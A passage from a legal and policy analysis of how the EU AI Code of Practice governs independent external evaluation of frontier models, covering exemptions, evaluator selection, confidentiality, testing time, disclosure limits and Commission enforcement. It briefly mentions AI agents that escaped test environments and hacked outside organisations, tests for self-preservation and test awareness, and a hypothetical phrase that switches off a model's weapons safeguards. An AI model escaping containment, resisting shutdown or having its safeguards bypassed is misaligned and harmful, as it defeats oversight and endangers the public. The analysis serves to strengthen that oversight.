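The Code allows this only if an exempt model can itself become a reference. Appendix 2.2 refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that a model that skipped those parts has not completed the assessment and so cannot be a reference. A developer could argue that an exempt model has completed everything the assessment required of it, but the first reading is better because it requires the developer to compare the fourth model with the first.

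A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone discovers after its release that it gives real help with a pathogen. The developer then has six months to find another reference or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped for the newer model. The newer model can stay on sale in the meantime, unless the developer has to conclude that its risks are unacceptable.

### When the search fails

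The second exemption applies if the developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies. The text gives a public call open for 20 business days (four weeks) as an example of such efforts. Soder and Oueslati had wanted that period to be a condition of any exemption.

The call is only an example, so a developer could search in other ways. Writing directly to every established evaluator of biological risk might take ten days and reach more suitable candidates than an advertisement. A developer could also follow the example while making little effort to find anyone, by posting a notice on an obscure web page for 20 business days in August.

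The Code does not define "early", but the search has to leave time for the evaluation. A developer that opens a four-week call four weeks before release may find an evaluator but have no time left for testing. Running out of time this way does not show that no evaluator was available. A developer worried about revealing its launch date can advertise for evaluators for the coming year without naming a model.

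The case is harder if the only qualified evaluator is not free until two weeks after the planned release. The developer can say that it failed to appoint anyone in time, but it chose the release date and could move it. Although the Code does not expressly require it to wait, given the chapter's purpose, a marketing schedule would not be a good enough reason to refuse a two-week delay for a model that might help people make weapons.

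How often developers genuinely fail to find a qualified outside evaluator depends on how many models need testing. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If each company released three models a year that needed outside tests for all four mandatory risks, there would be 60 to 180 evaluations a year. A team that spent 20 business days on each could do about 12 a year, so roughly 5 to 15 teams working full time could do them all. This estimate is rough, and releases tend to cluster, but it suggests that a shortage need not be permanent. The drafters also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission treated them all as models with systemic risk, a developer's claim that it could not find an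 evaluator would be much more believable.

A developer that says it found no evaluators may also have to explain whom it asked. The European Commission's call for workshop participants mentions the AI Office's Network of Evaluators, made up of people and organisations that agreed to join when they attended earlier workshops. The Code does not require developers to contact the network, but a search that left it out would be hard to call serious. Smaller developers may ask the AI Office for support.

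### What follows from a failed search

A developer whose search for an outside evaluator fails can still release the model. When it decides whether the risks are acceptable, it must take into account "the potential additional uncertainty" from having no outside evaluation.

For example, a developer might decide to release a model only if novices who use it complete a dangerous laboratory task no more than 30% of the time. In the developer's own trial, they complete it 24% of the time. Adding a safety margin of 5 percentage points for possible errors gives 29%, so the developer can release the model. Without an outside evaluation, it should use a larger margin. A margin of 8 points gives 32%, so the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the release, then assess the model again. A margin of 6 points gives exactly 30%, so it can release the model unchanged.

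The Code does not specify the size of the increase. A developer that takes the duty seriously could postpone a release, while another could only add a sentence about uncertainty to its report. The second developer would struggle to show that it had accounted for the uncertainty, but the AI Office would also struggle to show what the right margin was. The rule works best when the developer's own results are close to its limit, because even a modest increase then affects the decision.

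### When evaluators reject the confidentiality terms

The third test of qualification could let a developer avoid outside testing by drafting confidentiality terms that no careful evaluator would accept. An evaluator that needs access to commercial secrets must have agreed to protect them, so the developer can treat one that refuses to sign its agreement as unqualified. If every candidate refuses, the developer has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator and can claim the exemption.

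The best reply is that the test requires "having agreed to protect commercially confidential information", which an evaluator can do without accepting the developer's whole draft. For example, a draft might require the evaluator to keep the model's architecture secret and to let the developer approve every sentence of its report. An evaluator that accepts the first term but rejects the second has still agreed to protect commercially confidential information, so it passes the test.

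An evaluator that accepted the second term would also lose its independence under the Code. The developer therefore cannot validly appoint anyone who signs this draft, and it rules out everyone who refuses. Its own terms have then caused the failure to appoint an evaluator, so the failure did not occur "despite" its search efforts.

This deals with the obvious abuses, but not with disputes about how secrets are protected. A developer might demand unlimited compensation for any leak, which a large consultancy could insure against but a six-person non-profit could not. That term concerns protecting secrets, and the Code does not expressly require such terms to be reasonable. The non-profit could argue that the term defeats the chapter's purpose by excluding most evaluators. It would probably be right, but it has no procedure for getting a ruling before the model is released.

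As the European Commission describes it, the scoring system that the AI Office is developing could help a little. If the AI Office had already rated an evaluator as highly qualified, a developer would be unconvincing if it called that evaluator unqualified over a contract clause. A template confidentiality agreement from the AI Office would help more, because a developer that demanded stricter terms would have to explain each departure from it. Until there is one, an evaluator can protect itself by sending back a signed version of the terms it accepts, so that the developer cannot credibly report that the evaluator refused to protect its secrets.

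### Too little time

A developer can also appoint an evaluator but give it too little time to test the model properly. Appendix 3.4 requires enough time to design or adapt the tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

The 20-day figure, like the length of the public call, is an example, but it is harder to ignore because it sets a minimum for most evaluations. A developer that allows only five days, which is what the outside evaluators of two Claude models had in 2025, needs to explain why the case is unusual. Five days might be justified if the evaluator is repeating an automated test it designed for the previous model. A trial in which novices work in a laboratory for several weeks needs more than 20 days, so a developer that never allowed more would rule out one of the most informative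 methods.

Days should count toward the testing period only if the evaluator can use them. If an evaluator is given 20 days, but the developer takes eight to set up accounts and the model keeps crashing for four more, the evaluator has eight left for its tests. The developer may also still be training the model during the evaluation. The evaluator then tests an earlier version, and if the final one is much more capable, the results no longer describe the product.

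Developers can also skip some testing when they update a model. Under Measure 1.2, they need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Since several versions can count as the same model, a developer could reuse a spring biology evaluation for an autumn version that differs only in how it handles spreadsheets. This is sensible and frees scarce evaluators for more useful work. But a developer could also describe a major upgrade as a new version of an old model. The old results would then be appropriate only if the upgrade had not materially changed the risk. That judgement is much the same as the one under the first exemption, but Measure 1.2 does not list tests for making it.

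### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators access to it. The developer cannot avoid this by showing that its search for evaluators failed, but the exemption for similarly safe or safer models still applies.

The Code defines "appropriate" but doesn't say how many evaluators are "adequate" or set a minimum. It refers to evaluators in the plural, so one is presumably too few. The access must also serve its purpose of helping the developer learn whether a risk has become unacceptable, so three evaluators who all specialise in cyberattacks would not be an adequate number for biological risk.

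The number of evaluators, the published selection criteria and the security measures may all differ for the three things that the developer has to share:

| What evaluators can use | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|
| The most capable public version | Thirty evaluators, ordinary accounts, a short description of the planned research |
| Its hidden reasoning, if available | Ten evaluators, an agreement not to use the reasoning to train other models |
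| The version with the fewest safeguards, and its reasoning if available | Four evaluators, checks on identity and work history, dedicated devices |

The numbers and conditions in the table are invented. Differences of this kind are reasonable, but the developer cannot cite security to reduce the last group to zero, because "adequate" applies to that version too.

Because the criteria are published, a university group that meets all of them can ask why it was rejected, and so can journalists. But the Code does not require the developer to accept every qualified applicant, explain a rejection or hear an appeal. A developer could choose the four mildest critics from forty qualified applicants without breaking any express rule, though the choice would be harder to defend if those four lacked skills that the monitoring needed.

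Measure 3.5 sets no deadline for opening applications or answering them. If a developer takes four months to select evaluators for a model it replaces after six months, it has complied late, if at all. It could instead choose evaluators before the release and activate their accounts on release day.

### Retaliation and publication

Evaluators who publish bad news about a product may fear a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

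- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly allowed it;
- do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and, if they do access such data, collect only what is necessary, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows;
- do not intentionally use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public;
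- do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others in the supply chain;
- follow the developer's published procedure for the responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities.

The first three conditions concern intentional conduct, so an evaluator that left a model connected to the internet by mistake, as happened in the Irregular exercises in 2026, would not lose its protection for that reason alone. Under the fourth, an evaluator may tell a developer that it will publish on a certain date if the two have already agreed on a disclosure policy and timetable.

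The promise does not clearly cover commercial retaliation. A developer can decline to choose a critical evaluator again without suing anyone or blocking an account. This may be the more serious threat to an evaluator that needs access to do its work.

The developer writes the disclosure procedure, but under the fifth condition the procedure must state that the developer cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (six weeks). The period starts when someone tells the developer about the findings, so an evaluator should report them in writing and keep a copy.

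The developer can take longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. If an evaluator found a short phrase that switches off all the model's safeguards against weapons requests, and the developer needed three months to fix the problem, publishing the phrase after six weeks would help attackers. But the evaluator could usually report that the safeguards fail without revealing the phrase, so the exception rarely justifies suppressing a whole report.

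The Code sets no upper limit on these longer delays and does not specify who decides whether they are necessary. In practice the developer will decide first. An evaluator that disagrees and publishes anyway keeps its protection only if it turns out to be right, which may be too great a risk for a small organisation without lawyers.

### Do these protections apply before release?

The promise and the 30-day limit are both in Measure 3.5, which concerns post-market monitoring. Appendix 3.5, on pre-market evaluation, contains neither.

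The promise protects "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the developer selected for post-market access, since the preceding sentences are about them. The Code also uses cross-references elsewhere to apply a rule in two places, and Appendix 3.5 refers to the rules on resources and on background checks but not to the promise. An evaluator that tested a model before release could still argue that the promise covers it, because the Code uses the same defined term for both routes and evaluators who fear retaliation are less useful at either stage.

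Pre-market evaluators probably cannot rely on Measure 3.5 as worded, but other parts of the chapter give them some protection. The definition of independence requires contractual safeguards for their conclusions. Measure 8.3 lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including that a developer does not retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities based on work they did for the developer. Those people could include a hired evaluator, but non-retaliation is only an example of good practice, and the example would not help an evaluator that went to a newspaper.

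The gap matters most for publication, because nothing in Appendix 3.5 expressly prevents a pre-market contract from forbidding an evaluator to publish for a year. Evaluators would do well to copy the promise and the 30-day limit into the contract before they start work. A developer that has already accepted both for the period after release would find it awkward to object to them before release.

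### A release on 1 March 2027

The dates below show how these periods combine for a developer that plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027. Every weekday counts as a business day, including holidays.

| Date | Step | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer opens a public call for evaluators | |
| 29 January | The call closes | 20 |
| 1 February | Testing starts | |
| 26 February | Testing ends | 20 |
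| 1 March | The developer releases the model and sends the AI Office a full or interim Model Report | |
| 22 March | Latest date for a delayed full Model Report | 15 |
| 12 April | Latest date, in normal cases, to which the developer can hold back a finding it received on 1 March | 30 |

The call must open by 4 January, but that leaves time only for the search and the tests. Adding two weeks to choose an evaluator, sign contracts and complete checks, and one week to study the results, would move the start back to 14 December 2026. Even then, if the evaluator found a serious problem, there would probably not be enough time to fix it before 1 March.

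The developer may submit the full Model Report late only if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In the interim report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it need not justify having no outside evaluator. A developer that skipped the outside evaluation could therefore sell the model for three weeks before having to explain why it did so.

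The glossary does not define "business day", so the later dates could slip. If Good Friday and Easter Monday do not count, the limit on holding back the finding moves from 12 April to 14 April.

Few post-market evaluators will have findings ready on release day. If a model is released on 1 March, the developer takes four weeks to select evaluators and they test for another four, they will report on 26 April. The developer can delay publication of their findings until 7 June, 14 weeks after release.

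## What the AI Office can check and what signatories disclose

A signatory must state in its Model Report who tested the model and on what terms, and it may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office should have this information within weeks of a release, though the public may wait months for an evaluator's findings.

### What the Model Report must explain

Measure 7.3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a developer to describe the access and other resources it gave its outside evaluators and its own evaluation teams, so the AI Office can compare the two. Suppose the developer's staff spent eight weeks with a helpful-only version of the model that they could train further, while the outsiders had a chat window for five days. The developer would need to show that the outsiders had a much smaller task.

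The developer may instead arrange for the evaluators to send details of their access directly to the AI Office. Evaluators are more likely than the developer to report problems, such as losing four days of testing because the model kept crashing. But the developer decides whether to use this option, and presumably won't if it has something to hide.

Under Measure 7.4, a developer that used at least one outside evaluator must explain its choice "based on the qualification criteria", which are expertise, information security and agreement to protect commercial secrets. If it used none, it must justify how it met the conditions for an exemption. A developer that relies on the exemption for similarly safe or safer models must also show, under Measure 7.3, that both the new model and the reference model meet the exemption's criteria.

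Read literally, Measure 7.4 requires a developer to explain why its evaluator is competent and discreet, but not why it is independent, because independence is not one of the qualification criteria. A Model Report could therefore omit that the non-profit in the earlier comparison drew 40% of its income from the developer, and the AI Office would have to ask for that figure. The developer also does not have to explain why it turned other candidates down. It could pick the mildest critic from five qualified applicants and still give a truthful and complete explanation of its choice.

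A more serious gap arises when a developer uses outside evaluators for some risks but not others. The duty to have an outside evaluation applies to each systemic risk separately, but the duty to justify having no evaluator applies only if "no independent external evaluator was involved". A developer that hires a cybersecurity firm but finds no one to test for biological risks has involved an evaluator, so on a literal reading it need not explain the failed search. The better reading treats each risk separately, because the measure refers to Appendix 3.5, which does so. Under either reading, the developer must still give details of its safety margins, which should reflect the missing biology test. The AI Office could close the gap by asking developers to list their evaluators for each risk.

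The developer must also attach any available reports from its evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow and provided the evaluators keep control over publication. The developer's own confidentiality agreement would be a poor excuse for withholding an unfavourable report, since a company can waive the protection of its own secrets and the Act obliges the AI Office to protect what it receives. Even without the report, the developer must supply all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks.

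The AI Office gets at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation along with the results, and more if it asks. For outside tests before release, the developer might not have any samples, because it needs the evaluator's permission to store them. The evaluator would then have to agree to share them or send them directly to the AI Office.

If the full Model Report is late, a developer may send an interim report, which need not contain the Measure 7.4 explanation or the description of access. After submitting the full report, developers must generally update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every six months, and a serious incident or near miss can require an earlier update. A weak explanation should therefore come up for review again, unless the model's abilities have not changed or the developer is about to replace it.

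### Records the AI Office can ask for

Some of what the Model Report leaves out should be in the developer's files. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and provide them to the AI Office on request. Rejecting the only available specialist in biological risk surely counts as one. The developer may wait until the AI Office asks before compiling these records in one place. Until then, the evidence may consist of emails, draft contracts and notes of calls, so a rejected evaluator would be wise to keep its own copies.

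Developers must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If a model turns out in 2029 to have a dangerous ability that its 2027 tests missed, the AI Office can review how the developer and its evaluators looked for it.

### How the Code's wording limits discretion

The chapter limits a developer's freedom partly by defining "appropriate" as both suitable and necessary. This definition applies to the security protocols that an evaluator must have and to the security measures that a developer attaches to heightened access. The AI Office can therefore ask a developer that demanded a guarded room why a locked laptop would not have been enough.

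Much of Appendix 3.5 uses "adequate", which the glossary does not define. Evaluators must be "adequately" qualified, and developers must give them "adequate" access, information and time. A developer that rejects a microbiologist as insufficiently expert does not have to show that the rejection was necessary.

The recital that ties the chapter's interpretation to its purpose partly makes up for this. If a clause has two plausible readings, the developer should follow the one that leads to better knowledge of the risk. The developer therefore has a strong reason to explain a missing biology evaluation even when a cybersecurity firm took part. But the chapter's purpose is to understand and reduce risk, so an evaluator that loses an appointment to an equally good rival can't use the recital to complain of unfair treatment.

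Under another recital, signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that gave evaluators only a chat window would struggle to rule out the risk conclusively for a flagship model. A further recital, however, makes the depth of assessment and the detail of reporting proportionate to the risk. A small company with a model just inside the chapter's scope could reasonably cite this to justify a two-paragraph explanation of its choice, but a developer whose model can find and exploit software flaws by itself should give a long explanation.

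The AI Office is also limited because the Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. Since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, the Commission would have to argue that a developer with a poor evaluator, or none, had failed to evaluate its model or assess its risks properly. That would be fairly easy if the developer's own tests were also weak, and much harder if they were excellent. However, a signatory that departs from the Code can no longer cite it as proof of compliance on that point, and would have to show that it had met the Act's requirements another way.

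### The Commission's enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, request corrective measures and impose fines. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so they also cover Meta and the Chinese developers that have not signed the Code.

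The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds on which the Commission can fine a developer. Besides breaching the main duties, they include ignoring a request for information, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, failing to carry out a corrective measure, and refusing access to the model. These additional grounds could matter more for outside evaluation than breaches of the main duties. If a developer claims to have searched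 widely for an evaluator but wrote to only one, the Commission may find it easier to prove that the answer was misleading than that the search was inadequate. The ground of misleading information most naturally covers answers to formal requests, so the AI Office has good reason to repeat its important questions in a formal request, even if the Model Report already covers them.

The Commission's power to evaluate models is the strongest limit on a developer's control over who tests them. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. It may then evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

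The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Its rules differ from the Code's on almost every condition that a developer might use to exclude an evaluator.

| | Outside evaluation before release under the Code | Evaluation by the Commission |
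|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | The developer | The Commission, for example through a public call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel |
| The developer's say | It decides who is qualified | It may submit reasoned objections |
| Ties that count | Dependence on the developer or its control over conclusions | Shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months |
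| Information security | The evaluator must have protocols in place | The expert must have protocols or access to them |
| Depth of access | "Adequate" | Whatever suits the evaluation's objectives, which may include everything employees can reach |
| Recording of the tests | The developer needs the evaluator's permission | The Commission may order the developer to switch off logging |

The security rule would help the university group from the earlier comparison, because an expert who has "access to" suitable protocols can qualify. Virologists without a secure office could presumably work in someone else's. The contract rule is stricter than the Code because it also covers work for other developers. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically exclude an expert.

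A developer cannot veto the Commission's choice of expert, but it can object that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this. An unfavourable report by the expert about an earlier model would not be enough proof.

The regulation also shows that deep access and confidentiality are compatible, because experts may get access to the model's parameters and the machines that run it but must keep what they learn confidential. A developer could reply that public law binds the Commission's experts more tightly than a contract would bind a private evaluator. That is a reasonable argument for stricter safeguards in private evaluations, but not for refusing deep access.

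### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that the Office called them a "Simple request for information" and also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties.

The requests seem to have covered outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was interested in how much access developers give external evaluators and how they take account of outside safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the recipients, which included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission left out other such developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

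Virkkunen also asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. A developer could respond by tightening the conditions for evaluators, but might then have to explain to the same officials why the evaluators saw so little. The requests could still help by making developers defend both decisions together. If a developer cites the risk of theft to explain shallow access, the AI Office can ask why it did not give evaluators a controlled interface.

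A developer that doesn't answer a request can expect a second one and then a possible fine, according to Euractiv. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, as Mätzler notes. A rejected evaluator might use the complaint tool, but the implementing regulation gives only companies that build on a model the right to comment before the Commission closes a case started by their complaint.

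In October the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models after cyberattacks by AI systems, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation into AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

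As reported, neither step challenges a developer's choice of evaluator or its use of an exemption. The October investigation could still affect evaluators, because Anthropic's three incidents happened in an environment that an outside evaluation company supplied. If the Commission holds developers responsible for such escapes, they will have more reason to require isolation and live monitoring from every outside tester. Those conditions are sensible for hacking exercises, but a developer would have much less reason to impose them on a group that only asks the model biology questions.

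### What the public can see

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. The measure does not expressly require signatories to name the outside evaluators, describe their access or explain why there were none. No summary is necessary for a similarly safe or safer model, so outsiders may not learn that a developer claimed the exemption for such models.

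Signatories must publish two documents about outside evaluators, both for the post-market route: the criteria for selecting applicants and the procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, including the limit on delaying publication. These duties are among the easiest to enforce because anyone can check whether a company has put the documents on its website.

Published criteria are of little use if they are vague. A company that asks for "a strong record in AI safety" can reject almost anyone, whereas asking for one published evaluation of biological risk or three years' work in the field lets a rejected applicant show that it qualified. Security conditions should be specific too, because an applicant can plan and budget for encrypted laptops and named accounts but not for "robust data protection". Useful criteria would also state how many evaluators the company will accept and when it will answer.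 The Code requires neither, but without them a qualified applicant cannot tell whether the programme is full or the company has refused it.

Developers also publish information that the Code does not specifically require. For example, Anthropic publishes its isolation and monitoring conditions for cyber evaluations, so candidate evaluators can prepare for them before applying. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) points out a decision in the GPT-6 Astra card that readers could easily mistake for a technical detail. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

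That rule is cautious because it errs toward making the model look more dangerous, but another developer could choose to err the other way. An outside evaluator with a helpful-only version would have to guess less often. To judge a published score, readers therefore need to know which version the evaluators tested.

Martino Lena argues that the Code leaves developers to decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgements, so that they have to report each one in a comparable form. The Code already partly does this for the choice of evaluator, because Measure 7.4 identifies the decision and requires an explanation. Her criticism applies better to what the explanation contains. One developer could write ten pages with dates and names, while another could write that it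 chose a leading firm with extensive experience.

A common form would make such explanations easier to compare. For each risk, the developer could report how many evaluators it contacted, why it rejected those it did not choose, what share of the chosen evaluator's income it provides, which versions the evaluator tested and for how many days. The AI Office could then judge the answers against its proposed scores for evaluators. Martino Lena's list would not set any minimum standard, so a developer could fill in the form honestly and still have treated its evaluators badly. But the AI Office would at least notice if one company rejected far more candidates than the others.

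She also notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Measure 7.4 requires a developer to explain why it chose the evaluators it used, but not why it left out a well-known one, so the AI Office would have to ask Anthropic why it left out the institute.

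### Which choices the AI Office can reverse

The AI Office can discover most of a developer's choices, but usually only after the model is on sale.

| The developer's choice | How the AI Office learns of it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing a weak or dependent evaluator | From the full Model Report, though it may have to ask about financial ties | Give the results less weight, request corrective measures or test the model itself |
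| Using an exemption | From the full Model Report, though a failed search for only one risk may be missing | Reject the justification and press for an outside test of the released model |
| Giving evaluators too little access or time | From the full Model Report or the evaluators | Ask for a longer or deeper test |
| Rejecting a qualified candidate | From the developer's records or a complaint | Question the reasons, or appoint the candidate as its own expert |
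| Picking friendly evaluators after release | From the published criteria and the developer's records | Press for others to have access while the model is still on sale |

Neither the Code nor the implementing regulation lets the AI Office appoint an evaluator to the developer's own assessment. If the developer chooses badly, the AI Office can only arrange a second test. The Commission could then appoint the group the developer rejected as its own experts, with access to everything the developer's employees can see. That possibility should deter developers from rejecting a group because they expect harsh findings, though how strongly depends on how often the Commission uses this power.

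Even a quick case would take months. Suppose the developer in the earlier timeline releases its model on 1 March 2027 and sends the full Model Report on 22 March. The AI Office reads it in two weeks and requests the records of the search on 5 April, with three weeks to reply. Four weeks after the reply, on 24 May, the Commission sends preliminary findings. The developer must have at least 21 days to respond, so the Commission could not fine it before the middle of June, 15 weeks after the release. All the intervals except the 21 days are invented. Real investigations would probably take longer, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

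The Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, which can include keeping a model off the market. It needs evidence that, at first sight, shows an infringement, and there must be urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missing outside evaluation would rarely be enough on its own. The case would be stronger if the developer had skipped the evaluation without a good reason and its own tests had come close to its risk limit.

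The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time in court. A developer that skips an evaluation in 2027 could therefore be fined in the 2030s, although the fine would not help anyone the model had already harmed.

The AI Office has the most influence over the choice of evaluator before the model is released. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should know that a release is coming. The AI Office also receives the developer's safety framework, which the developer must approve at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and share within five business days. The framework describes the risk assessment process only at a high level and need not name an evaluator,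 but officials can ask at that stage who will test the model for each risk and whether the search for evaluators has started. If it has not, the developer still has time to postpone the release.

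## How the terms compare with voluntary testing arrangements

Outsiders tested unreleased models for years before the Code required it. METR dates its first published work with developers, on GPT-4 and Claude, to March 2023. Much outside testing in 2026 still depends on private agreements that no law requires developers to sign. Developers set the terms of these agreements themselves, so comparing them with the Code's terms is a good way to measure how much discretion the Code takes away. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all signed the Code's safety chapter and may use privately arranged tests to meet its requirements.

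### Government testers

The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has voluntary arrangements with five developers. It started with Anthropic and OpenAI, then added agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft to test frontier models before deployment, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

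The full texts of these agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has a right to a minimum number of days, what checks its staff must pass, or whether a developer can hold back a result. AISI's detailed terms with developers seem to be confidential too.

Much of what is known comes from the developers. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the developers' testing terms, using their published documents and survey answers. The two government institutes, CAISI and AISI, were among nine outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards, and AISI tested similar areas. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI instead tested whether the model would act to preserve itself and whether it recognised that it was in a test. AISI received an early version on 22 September 2025, a week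 before the release.

Under voluntary arrangements, the developer decides whether a government institute gets access to a model. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access. The Code would not have required Anthropic to provide that access, because signatories do not have to use any particular evaluator.

A government institute could presumably serve as the outside evaluator under the Code. It does not depend on the developer for money, and it may know classified details of weapons or cyberattacks that few private evaluators know. Shared methods may also make its results easier to compare with those of private evaluators. AISI (2026) reports that an international network of such institutes has completed its first best-practice guidance, which it wrote with third-party evaluators in mind, but guidance on method does not give anyone a right to test a model.

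### Private evaluators before a release

Most private evaluators test an unreleased model because the developer invites them, and developers make only qualified commitments to do so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the research centre GovAI, quotes three companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, likewise says its members use third-party assessment "where appropriate". Microsoft wanted the Code to say something similar.

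The table shows the terms the Future of Life Institute found for four companies that have since had to apply the Code.

| | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named testers | AISI, Apollo Research | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, AISI and CAISI | None | None |
| Longest continuous access | About a week for AISI | Two to three weeks | Three to five weeks | More than five weeks |
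| Deepest access | An early version, through an API | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | Prompts and replies, no filters | Helpful-only or base version, no filters |
| Records of the tests | Not kept | Not kept if the evaluator asks and it is technically feasible | Not kept | Not kept |
| Publication of results from before release | After company review and possible redaction | After company approval | Google writes the report | After company review and possible redaction |

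OpenAI's longest access period is at most 15 business days, five fewer than the minimum the Code gives for most evaluations. OpenAI presumably settled these terms before the Act's duties began in August 2025, since it released GPT-5 only five days after that. xAI reported the longest access but did not name its evaluators, so nobody else can ask them what they managed to do in that time.

One drawback of testing an early version is that the developer may change the model before release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them on the early versions and the final one. This helps if the developer can repeat the test faithfully, but an evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret may be reluctant to explain how to do so.

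OpenAI's publication terms depended on when the test took place. Evaluators that tested GPT-5 independently after its release could publish without OpenAI's approval. Results from before the release were covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish them so that it could protect confidential information. OpenAI also made the final decision about what went into its system card. METR still published its full report on GPT-5, so requiring approval did not necessarily prevent publication. However, people who read only the system card saw only what OpenAI had agreed to include.

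Google DeepMind did more of the work itself. It paid outside testers for their time and let them choose their own methods. The testers gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The Code requires evaluators to reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. This arrangement fits that requirement poorly, because an evaluator that only supplies transcripts for the company to judge reaches hardly any conclusions of its own.

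The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. In early 2025 METR was able to evaluate two DeepSeek models without the company's involvement because DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer prevent outside evaluation, though it can still refuse evaluators access before release.

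Companies publish little about how they vet private evaluators, but some evaluators describe their own precautions. Apollo Research, which mainly studies whether models deceive their developers, shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and keeps staff off any evaluation of an organisation in which they have a financial interest.

Even an experienced evaluator has security problems. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. They failed, and METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case. It has since increased its spending on security. The stolen key gave access only to public models, but developers still have good reason to ask even trusted evaluators how they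 store their keys.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

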